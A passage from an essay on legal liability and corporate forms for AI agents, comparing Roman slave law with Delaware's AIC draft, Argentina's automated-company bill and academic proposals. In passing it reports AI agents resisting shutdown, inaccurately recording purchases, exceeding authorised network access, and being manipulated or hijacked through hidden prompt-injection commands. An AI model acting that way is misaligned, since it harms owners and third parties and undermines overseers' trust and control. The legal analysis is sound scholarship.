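In autumn 2026 American politicians began to argue over whether these rules were enough. The Trump administration preferred lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But legal experts doubted that current law would always make creators liable, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

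Suppose Andon Labs tells Luna to cut costs and obey the law, and Luna breaks into a supplier's computer to find out the lowest price the supplier would accept. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, but nobody at Andon Labs or Anthropic intended the break-in, and prosecutors cannot charge Luna. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, says an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

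Weil is right about many criminal cases, but civil law covers more conduct because negligence does not require intent. The supplier could argue that Andon Labs should have restricted Luna's access to the internet, or that Anthropic should have trained the model not to break into computers. It would still have to prove carelessness, so it might well recover nothing if both companies had been careful. Even if one had been careless, courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss.

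Members of Congress have proposed two solutions. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so the supplier would still have to show that Anthropic's precautions fell short. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would help victims but might make a developer pay for harm caused by a customer's reckless instructions.

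On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state accuses the company of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading people about its safety work. Because the case concerns the developer's own precautions, California does not have to show that an AI agent can commit a wrong.

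## Proposals to give AI agents a fund or a company of their own

If Luna, the AI agent that runs the shop in San Francisco, makes a ruinous deal for Andon Labs, the company owes the full price. A Roman master's liability for his slave's deals was often limited to the *peculium*, the fund he had let the slave manage. Several scholars have suggested a similar limit for people who use AI agents. Officials in Delaware and Argentina have gone further and drafted laws that would let an AI agent run a company.

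### The digital peculium

Andrew Katz, an English technology lawyer, compared software agents with Roman slaves in a 2008 article, *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*. Both could make deals for someone else without owning anything. The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo developed the comparison in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), where he proposed a "digital peculium". He wanted to keep robots' deals from ruining their owners, while assuring the people who dealt with the robots that there was money to pay them.

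Suppose a wine merchant sets aside $50,000 for an AI agent to buy wine with, and the agent orders $80,000 worth from one vineyard. The vineyard can claim the $50,000, but not the merchant's house. A Roman creditor had to find out what another household's accounts contained, whereas a bank could show the vineyard the agent's balance before the vineyard accepted the order. The vineyard could then ask for a guarantee or refuse to sell. But the balance might fall before the vineyard was paid, unless the bank had reserved the money.

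This works best for contracts. A cyclist knocked down by a delivery robot cannot check the balance of the robot's fund beforehand, and the Roman action on the *peculium* did not cover injuries either.

In *Bridging the Accountability Gap of Artificial Intelligence*, Klaus Heine and Alberto Quintavalla point out that Roman law had several remedies side by side, which served different interests, and that lawyers gradually adjusted the balance of risk between owners and creditors. On this view, a digital peculium would copy only one part of the Roman system. Lawmakers could cap the losses of someone who gives an agent a small sum to trade with, but make a business pay in full if it puts an agent in charge of a shop.

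Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, objects to using the law of slavery as a model for AI. The *peculium* was useful to masters because they owned people and could take everything those people earned. Calling software a slave can also make slavery sound like a technical arrangement. The usual reply is that borrowing a liability rule from the law of slavery does not endorse slavery. The reply is right on that narrow point, since Roman fathers also gave a *peculium* to their free children, and a rule that caps a debt at the value of a fund can work without slaves.

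The comparison also has a practical weakness. A slave often had his own reasons to look after the fund, which might feed his family or buy his freedom. A fund gives an AI agent no such reasons, so its developer would have to train it to be careful, or its user would have to supervise it.

### How Delaware's company would work

In a digital peculium the user still owns the money, but under Delaware's proposal it would belong to a separate legal person, an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, combines rules for AICs with a temporary pilot programme, or "regulatory sandbox", in which a state committee would choose who could form one.

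Suppose Wick, a small Delaware company, wants an AI agent to sell candles wholesale.

1. **Formation.** Wick files a certificate that names it as the AIC's only member, which is roughly a sole shareholder. The certificate must describe the AIC's purpose in reasonable detail. A member can be a human being or a Delaware company, but not another AIC.
2. **Funding.** Wick pays in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized".
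3. **Management.** Wick designates an AI agent as manager. Under section 81-301 the manager "is an agent of the AIC", so its deals bind the AIC and not Wick. It must record everything it does. If the AIC loses its manager, Wick must run the business itself and designate a replacement within 30 days.
4. **Profits.** Either Wick or the AI agent can decide to pay profits to Wick, provided that the AIC remains adequately capitalised afterwards.
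5. **Closure.** Wick can dissolve the AIC at any time. A judge can also dissolve it for good reason, for instance because it is short of capital or trades outside its stated purpose.

American law normally requires an agent to be a person. The proposal avoids this requirement by defining "person" to include an AI agent, but only where the word refers to a manager. The agent would not otherwise be a legal person. It would own nothing, and only the member could sue in the AIC's name.

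### What the agent is presumed to know and intend

In *Quoine v B2C2*, judges in Singapore looked at what a programmer knew to decide what knowledge to attribute to two trading programs. Delaware's drafters instead presume, in section 81-103, that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training.

This would probably settle the case of the supplier who types $4 instead of $40 for a case of candles. A capable agent can work out that the price is a mistake, so the AIC is presumed to know it, and the supplier has a good argument for cancelling. But the presumption is very wide, because a language model trained on much of the internet could derive many obscure facts that no human manager would know. The draft does not explain what evidence would rebut the presumption.

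The agent is also presumed to have intended whatever it did and any consequences that a prudent person could have foreseen. If an agent orders hooks that are too weak and a mirror falls on a customer, a court might have to presume that the agent meant to hurt her. The accident would then be treated as a deliberate wrong, which liability insurance often does not cover. The drafters mention the AIC in the rule on knowledge but not in the rule on intention, so a court would still have to decide whether the agent's presumed intention counts as the company's. Neither presumption applies to the member.

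### When the member pays

Under Section 81-303, as under the usual rule for companies, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harmful act took place, and only then, the section also bars a victim from arguing that the AIC was only the member's instrument or that it acted as the member's agent.

To be adequately capitalised, an AIC must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for that business and pay its debts on time. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set this minimum. A victim who wanted to use the agency argument might have to reconstruct the AIC's accounts for the day of the accident.

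The member is liable even for a well-funded AIC if the member used it for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or caused or allowed it to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The draft counts a violation of law as wilful if the person should have known that the law prohibited such conduct, so a merely careless member could be liable.

Members must also keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and under section 81-403 its creditors can enforce this duty. This may undermine the limit on members' liability. If a court orders Wick's AIC to pay $10 million for a warehouse fire, its liabilities will exceed its assets, and it will no longer be adequately capitalised. Read literally, the draft would then require Wick to pay in more than $10 million, less any surplus the AIC already had. Yet section 81-303 protects the member from paying the AIC's debts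 "by way of contribution or otherwise". The drafters probably did not intend the duty to remove this protection, but a judge would have to reconcile the two sections.

### How the draft compares with the Roman remedies

| Situation under the draft | Closest Roman remedy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The member puts an AI agent in charge of a business | *Institoria*, for appointed managers | The master owed the whole debt, but the member owes nothing merely for the appointment |
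| Creditors claim the AIC's assets | *De peculio*, for debts up to the value of the fund | The master first deducted what the slave owed him, but the member's loans have no such priority |
| The member knows that the AIC is trading | *Tributoria*, for trade the master knew about | The master lost his priority by knowing, but the member always knows and keeps its limit |
| The member has received money from the AIC | *De in rem verso*, for the master's gain | The master owed whatever the slave had used for him, but the member can usually keep profits that were proper when paid |
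| The AIC trades outside its purpose | None | A master was not liable as appointer for such deals, but a member who allows them may be |

The rule in the last row is the opposite of the Roman one, because trading outside the stated purpose is one of the few things that can make the member personally liable.

In such a case, the AIC might still argue against a customer that it had no power to make the contract, because it has power to act only within its purpose and outsiders are deemed to know whatever is in its public filings. A candle buyer in Ohio would be deemed to know about a certificate in a Delaware office, whereas Ulpian expected a Roman shopkeeper to put his warning where customers could read it.

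### The 10,000 example under the draft

Suppose Wick's AIC has the same assets and debts as the slave's fund in the Roman example. It has $10,000 in cash and owes $3,000 to Wick and $6,000 to each of two outsiders, A and B. Assume that the minimum capital is $2,000, all three debts rank equally, and there are no taxes or costs.

The AIC owes $15,000, so it needs assets of just over $17,000 to be adequately capitalised. Wick must pay in $7,000. The AIC can then pay A and B in full and repay Wick's loan, which leaves $2,000 for Wick when the AIC closes. Wick has paid in $7,000 and received $5,000 back, so it has spent $2,000, the same amount a Roman master paid if he had appointed the slave as manager.

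If a judge instead decides that the member's limit overrides the duty to top up, the three creditors share the $10,000 in proportion to their claims. A and B receive $4,000 each and Wick $2,000, the same division as under *tributoria*.

The outcome changes again if Wick itself has little money. Suppose Wick owes the full $7,000 but has only $1,000, and the AIC refuses to repay its loan from Wick while Wick still owes it money.

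| How the draft applies | Member's position | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member must top up in full | Keeps nothing and pays $2,000 more | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Member's limit overrides the duty to top up | Keeps $2,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Member must top up but has only $1,000 | Keeps nothing and pays $1,000 more | $5,500 | $5,500 |

A and B lose only $500 each in the last case because the AIC already held most of what it owed them. Someone with a large injury claim would do much worse. If the AIC had no other debts and its carelessness caused $100,000 of damage, the victim could collect the AIC's $10,000 and Wick's $1,000 but would lose the other $89,000. Wick's owners would owe nothing unless a court disregarded Wick's separate existence, which American courts do only in exceptional cases.

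The proposal addresses part of this problem by barring one AIC from owning another, but an ordinary company with no money can still own one. A member that cannot pay is still required to top up the AIC's funds, but a claim against a company with no money is worth nothing. If the member goes bankrupt, it loses its membership, and the AIC must close because it no longer has a member.

As a further safeguard, the pilot requires applicants to prove when they apply that they are adequately capitalised themselves. The draft defines "adequately capitalised" only for AICs, so the committee would have to decide what it means for Wick. The draft does not expressly require Wick to keep its own money after applying, and it does not require liability insurance.

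During the pilot, AICs could deal only with companies and other organisations. This protects consumers like the two doctors who bought mugs from Luna, but not a passer-by or neighbour whom the business injures.

### Supporters and sceptics

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that AI agents will do business whatever lawmakers decide. If the United States offers them no legal form, they write, the activity will move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A company gives victims a definite party to sue. Both writers have an interest in the proposal's success. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would run the pilot, and Nay heads Norm Ai, an AI company that leads the partnership developing the framework.

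Their argument is strongest for agents whose owners nobody can identify. But people who hide behind anonymous software are unlikely to apply to a state committee that demands their names and records. Customers of a business like Andon Labs already know whom to sue. If Andon Labs ran its shop through an AIC, they could also sue the AIC, which would have a guaranteed minimum of cash, but they would find it harder to hold Andon Labs itself liable.

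Under the text, if a member underfunds the AIC, a victim can argue that the AIC was the member's agent or instrument, but still has to win that argument. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also describe the member as losing its protection if it fails to fund the AIC, which is less favourable to members than the text.

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, an American professor of business law, doubts that the AIC would give owners the protection they want. Besides the duty to top up, section 81-302 gives some support for this doubt, because it leaves people liable under other law for their own conduct. If Wick carelessly chose an unreliable agent or ignored warnings about it, a victim could sue Wick for that carelessness without relying on agency law. An AIC would best protect a careful member, but existing law already makes it hard to recover anything from a careful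 business.

Jenkins raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. One answer is that limited liability also protects investors when human managers do harm. In those cases, however, victims can also sue the manager personally, and prosecutors can charge the manager.

The draft had not yet reached the legislature on 19 November 2026, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Jenkins expected it to be introduced in 2027. Three fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it, and the act would expire after three years unless legislators extended it. The pilot is meant to collect evidence for a permanent law, but Quinn notes that many of the records would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Outsiders might therefore struggle to check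 how well the companies had behaved.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a broader bill on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would replace the country's general companies law. Under article 14 of the bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, any type of company could become an "automated company" if AI agents or other autonomous systems did its ordinary work without employees. The company would have to declare this in its founding document and include the word *Automatizada* in its name.

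Article 14 makes the company liable, with its own assets, for damage its AI agents cause. Under article 18, members of most types of company risk only what they have agreed to contribute. Article 14 has no equivalent of Delaware's capital test or its duty to top up. Article 24 lets one single-member company be the member of another, so an owner could stack several, whereas Delaware's drafters prohibit an AIC from owning another AIC. But article 3 lets a court disregard a company's separate legal personality if it has been used to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of fraudulent intent.

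The most autonomous form of company in the bill is modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that members run through software on a blockchain. Although press reports often describe the bill as allowing companies without humans, this form would still need a human representative to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to legal analyses cited in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The promoter's liability could protect the organisation's first creditors, but not necessarily someone it injures five years later. Article 14 does not impose these requirements on an ordinary automated company.

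The government has since retreated. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported on 11 August that a Senate committee had taken up the stalled bill again. Nine days later, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government would amend it to require a responsible person behind every automated company. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, spoke of "physical" people being responsible. But she also said the management body should include at least one legal person able to control the automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. Unless the final wording requires a human, an owner could fill the post with a company that has no money.

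The bill was still in committee on 20 August. A separate proposal in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* ("Regime for Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility"), covers automated companies.

### Milei and Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the Argentine plan soon after the government announced it. According to The Next Web's summary, he argued that removing the accountable human from a company's decisions creates the kind of gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei had compared the plan with the Dutch East India Company, an early company with shareholders. Harari replied that the Dutch company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia",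 after the city the Dutch built on the site of Jayakarta.

Milei answered on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026). He argued that any extra risk from AI-run firms strengthens the case for making them legal persons, because victims need to know which assets they can claim. He said that if an AI cheated him, he would rather have a company to sue than no protection.

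Under most existing law, victims can claim against the person or business that used the AI agent, who may have far more money than the automated company. Milei's argument would be good if victims otherwise had no protection. It also needs a rule about how much the company must own, since an almost empty fund is of little use to victims.

Milei also found a tension in Harari's position. Harari had said that an AI would behave recklessly because nobody can imprison it, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death. Milei concluded that such a firm might be more careful than a human executive. But a company with $10,000 is bankrupt whether it causes $50,000 of damage or $50 million, so the threat of bankruptcy gives it no reason to prefer the smaller accident. To avoid bankruptcy, it might also hide its losses or gamble to recover them. Whether an AI agent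 would try to avoid bankruptcy at all depends on how its developer trained it.

Milei had a fair reply about the history. The Dutch state had given the East India Company the power to wage war, make treaties and govern territory, which no candle wholesaler would have. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. That is an argument against giving agents rights of their own, but it is less relevant to a company that humans own, which mainly affects how much those humans can lose.

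### Many small companies, one defective model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a more serious problem for all these proposals in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He notes that AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. Each company may meet its capital requirement and still have too little money to pay for a serious accident.

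Suppose a firm operates 50 delivery robots and has $1 million to cover accidents. If one company runs all the robots and one of them causes $1 million of damage, the victim can recover the full amount. If the firm instead puts each robot in its own company with $20,000, the total is the same, but the victim can recover only $20,000. Zucca finds that owners keep most of this advantage even if each company runs a few units instead of one.

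Roman masters could do something similar, since Ulpian treated the creditors of a slave's two shops separately. But a master had to buy another slave or fit out another shop, and copying software is much easier. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself just to speed up a home internet connection.

Zucca's second point is that many of these companies would run on the same model. A defect in that model could cause them all to make the same mistake on the same day. Roman slaves were different people with different faults, such as dishonesty or poor arithmetic, and did not all make the same mistake at once.

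Suppose each of the 50 robots has a one in a hundred chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year. If the accidents are independent, the firm will usually have one or none in a year, and an insurer can cover them by pooling many such firms. Now suppose instead that the robots share a defect that has a one in a hundred chance each year of making all 50 fail at once. The expected damage is the same, but it comes as a single $50 million loss, and the firm's $1 million would cover 2 percent of it. If the insurer's other customers use the same model, their robots would fail too, so pooling would not help.

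Capital rules may not cover this danger. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred. If a shared defect is likely to appear only once in five hundred years, a company could satisfy such a rule without holding any capital against it, and would gain almost nothing by preventing it.

The model's developer is best placed to find a shared defect, but Zucca argues that under current rules developers pay for only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. He compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells the risk to investors. Regulators make the bank keep at least 5 per cent of that risk to give it some reason to lend carefully. According to Zucca, an AI developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the businesses using its model could not pay. If nobody can observe how much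 safety work the developer does, it would need to pay for all the harm its defects cause. Unlike investors, victims never agreed to take the risk and cannot charge for it.

Zucca would make companies under common control liable for harm the others cause. Zucca would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. Delaware's draft does neither. It lets each AIC have only one member but does not limit how many AICs a member can form, although the committee could refuse extra applications during the pilot. The AIC's capital comes from the member, which will often be a business that bought its agent from someone else. A developer that only supplied the model would not have to contribute.

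## Which of the old contradictions return with AI agents

Andon Labs profits from Luna without approving each thing it does. Anthropic owns the model, and Andon Labs controls the instructions and records. So the causes of four of the six old contradictions are present here too. The other two arose only for beings that can think or suffer, and people disagree about whether AI agents can do either.

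| Old contradiction | Does it return with AI agents? |
|---|---|
| The owner's loss depends on the value of the thing, not on the harm | Only if lawmakers introduce a cap |
| Punishing the thing makes its owner pay | In changed form, because deleting a copy costs almost nothing |
| Responsibility becomes unclear when the thing changes hands | Yes, and copying makes it worse |
| Owners profit from independence and gain by not knowing | Yes |
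| The law imposes duties without rights | Not under current law, but one proposal would bring it back |
| Protecting the thing limits what its owner may do | Only if AI systems have interests of their own |

### Surrendering a copy

A Roman master who knew nothing of his slave's wrong could lose no more than the slave was worth. If a legislature applied this rule to Luna, and Luna caused $100,000 of damage, Andon Labs could hand over Luna's instructions and records, keep a copy, and reopen the shop the same afternoon. It would lose almost nothing, however much damage Luna had done.

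The victim might demand the model instead, but the model belongs to Anthropic and is worth so much that the cap would hardly ever limit the payment. English jurors had a similar choice when they decided whether to forfeit a cart's wheel or the whole cart. With software, the choice would decide whether the victim gets almost nothing or enough to cover almost any loss.

Existing law does not limit a careless business's liability to the value of its software, so this contradiction returns only if lawmakers introduce a cap. Delaware's draft would do so by limiting many claims to what an AI-run company owns. A fund is a better limit than the price of a copy of the software, but it still depends on what the owner put in rather than what the victim lost.

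### Deleting a copy

When Virginia hanged Tom, it destroyed property that his owner had paid for. Deleting a copy of an AI agent, by contrast, costs the owner too little. Deletion may also fail to prevent further harm. Killing a dog stops it from biting again, but if a defect in the model caused the harm, the next copy will have the same defect.

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that penalties could still influence the agent itself. AI agents already change course when they meet obstacles or costs. A penalty that gets in the way of an agent's goals should therefore change what it does, whether or not it is conscious, as long as the penalty falls on the right agent.

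They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty so that no court can take it. To deter the twins, the law must therefore treat them as two agents if they are selfish and as one if they share their goals.

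Deleting one copy of a model ends the pursuit of its goal only if the other copies don't share that goal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note that Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. It did so partly because some models had acted to avoid being shut down. The promise would remove a reason to resist shutdown only if the goals belong to the model as a whole rather than to a single conversation.

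Punishing one copy of a model would hurt hardly anyone. A court could instead order the developer to withdraw the entire model, but that would hurt more than the developer. It would also hurt every business that relied on the model, many of them badly, even though most would have done nothing wrong.

### Which AI did it?

In Rome, someone harmed by a slave could sue whoever had since bought him, because everyone could see that he was the same man. Luna, the AI agent that runs a shop for Andon Labs, has kept its name and its shop but now runs on a different model. If Andon Labs sold the business, the software would not show whether the buyer had acquired the same agent that placed an order last August. This hardly matters while customers can sue Andon Labs, but it would matter a great deal if nobody knew whose agent had caused the harm.

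Arbel, Goldstein and Salib illustrate the problem with a story about a home internet connection in 2030. An AI agent copies itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The records show that something using the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

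The three scholars distinguish "thin" identification, which links what an AI did to a human who can be sued or prosecuted, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agent itself, meaning a program or group of programs with stable, shared goals, so that penalties fall on the right one. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner cannot predict or watch everything an agent does. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable for an employee's murderous rampage.

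Some scholars consider thick identification, which means identifying the AI agent itself, the more urgent task. But for a victim who wants compensation, finding the human matters more, since an AI agent has no money of its own. The old problem of who must answer for the harm returns here in a harder form. The owner and the hirer of a slave could blame each other, but a chain of AI agents may involve several developers, businesses and users, and some of the agents may no longer exist.

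### The A-corp

Their remedy is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. The state would record its human owners and issue it a digital key. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's only if it carried that key. The AI agent in charge could give other agents limited permission to act.

Registration would tell victims which humans were behind an A-corp. The argument about identifying the agents themselves is more speculative:

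1. Whatever an AI agent is trying to do, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both.
2. An agent that gave the key to a program with different goals could lose them, so it would share control only with programs whose goals matched its own.
3. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close.
4. Each survivor would therefore behave like a single agent, and would take care to avoid paying damages.

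*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a shorter statement of the proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, criticises Argentina's bill for leaving out the register and the keys. Without them, a victim might have a right to sue an automated company but be unable to find out which one.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that governments could require such companies to register before using American markets or computing power. Their own example of the twins suggests a harder objection. Suppose ten A-corps run on the same model and share its goals. The law ought to count them as one agent, but the register would list ten, so one could take all the risks and pay damages until its money ran out while the other nine carried on.

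Courts can sometimes reverse a transfer made to cheat creditors, but that does not help if the risky company never had much money. Zucca makes the same complaint about dividing a business into many small companies. A-corps would therefore probably do more to help victims find a defendant than to make AI agents careful.

### A shopkeeper that could not refuse

The fourth contradiction came from letting a slave or a captain work without supervision. Several companies have tried letting AI agents do the same. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the office shop that Luna's predecessor, Claudius, ran for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

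The customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff 25 per cent off when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a problem and said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the shop lost money.

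Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports better results. The company used newer models and made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and the business rarely had a losing week. Anthropic also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots.

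Staff then found new tricks. One employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system. They got a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the entire stock for free, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the losses at more than $1,000.

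The Pharisees worried about slaves who were angry with their masters, but Claudius had no grudge against its owner. Anthropic suspects that the trouble came from training the model to be helpful, and customers took advantage of it. So when an owner is liable for what an AI agent does, anyone who can send the agent a message may be able to ruin the owner.

The rule should therefore be narrower than the Pharisees' exemption. A customer who tricks an agent into a bad bargain should not be able to enforce it, and UNCITRAL's exception for actions that the other side knew were unexpected would sometimes prevent enforcement. But if the customer tricks the agent into harming somebody else, exempting the owner would leave the victim without compensation.

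### A market full of agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, simulated markets in which AI agents dealt with each other. The markets were for Mexican food and for contractors, with an agent for each of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. If a customer wanted flautas at a restaurant with live music, for example, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with them and paid for an order.

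The researchers valued each order at twice the average price of its items. A customer who got everything they had asked for gained that value minus the price they paid. Otherwise, they lost what they paid. For example, a meal that usually cost $12 was valued at $24, so a customer who paid $10 for it gained $14. If the customer had also asked for live music and the restaurant had none, they lost $10.

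Some of the simulated businesses cheated by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hiding commands to the buying agents in their business descriptions. When the buying agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the cheating businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but in some tests it always accepted the first offer it received. All the models favoured early offers, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones, even when a slower one was better.

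These were models from 2025 in an invented market. Newer ones are probably harder to trick, but they still make mistakes. Fortune (2026) describes Vendo, a newer vending agent from Andon Labs, which refused to supply illegal goods. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference where people expected the goods.

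### Owners who do not notice

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to approve them. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic secretly ran parallel markets in which each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, giving the weaker model's 4.06 and the stronger model's 4.05 on a scale whose midpoint, 4, meant fair. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference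 to its results.

These owners did not know that their agents were doing badly, but others may prefer not to know. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that an AI agent's autonomy can shield the people behind it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction and knew nothing about the copying, while the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. California's ban on blaming the AI would not settle such a case, because the user can plead ignorance without claiming that the AI was responsible.

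Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look at what the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence about the people who built and used it. Such evidence might help a court see that a user's vague instruction was an invitation to break the law, but it would not prove much against an owner who had chosen a well-tested agent and given it sensible limits.

Owners therefore benefit once again from not knowing what their agents do, but they have less excuse. A Roman slave might trade overseas for months before his master heard from him, whereas an AI agent can record every message and payment as it happens. A court could reasonably ask why the owner did not check the records. If there are too many for a person to read, the owner can use another AI agent to check them, but Seymour Cash's track record suggests that the second agent should run on a different model.

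### Duties without rights

Recent statutes in California and New York already refer to conduct by an AI model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it (Kolt 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*), but this wording does not make the model a criminal.

In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) calls this the fictive approach and thinks it will become harder to use. A court cannot easily decide whether a human would have broken the law by talking to hundreds of people at once and then erasing the memory of it. The approach also fails for laws that apply only to AI agents, since no human could break them. O'Keefe would instead make AI agents "legal actors", with real duties but no rights.

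This could help the customer injured by the falling mirror, since vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer. If Luna had a duty to take care, the customer could argue that Luna broke it. A court that compared Luna to an employee could then make Andon Labs pay, even if the company itself had been careful.

Legislators who adopted the proposal would, however, create something with duties and no rights, which is close to Tom's position under Virginia law. O'Keefe has a different purpose, which is to have AI agents refuse illegal orders, and leaves open whether they should have rights later. But if evidence emerged that AI systems had interests, the businesses that owned them would have a financial reason to resist giving them rights, as slaveholders did.

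In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay offer a way to avoid this by separating the question of whether an AI system is a legal person from the question of who should answer for what it does. They argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. In 1954, Virginia judges enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because he had appeared serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes, though companies have no minds. A court could therefore treat what an AI agent did as intentional and attribute it to the business that used it, without giving the agent duties or rights.

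Gervais and Nay disagree with O'Keefe mainly over what vicarious liability requires. O'Keefe says it requires a wrong by the agent, but concedes that courts could pretend there was one. Gervais and Nay think the law already relies on such fictions. Their approach could compensate the same victims without creating something the law can blame but not protect, which is a good reason to prefer it while nobody knows whether AI systems have interests. Nay leads the company behind Delaware's framework, but the argument does not depend on that proposal.

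### A ban on cruelty to Claude

In October 2026 Anthropic banned users from being cruel to its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the ban applies only in extreme cases, where someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) reports that the ban still allows frustration, criticism and testing.

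The ban on cruelty to Claude is part of Anthropic's usage policy, so it restricts customers but not Anthropic, which can still retrain its models or stop running them. Skipwith, who hired out an enslaved man named Jefferson on condition that he not work with explosives, also restricted the hirer but not himself. However, Skipwith stood to lose the value of a slave, whereas a cruel user does not make Claude worth less.

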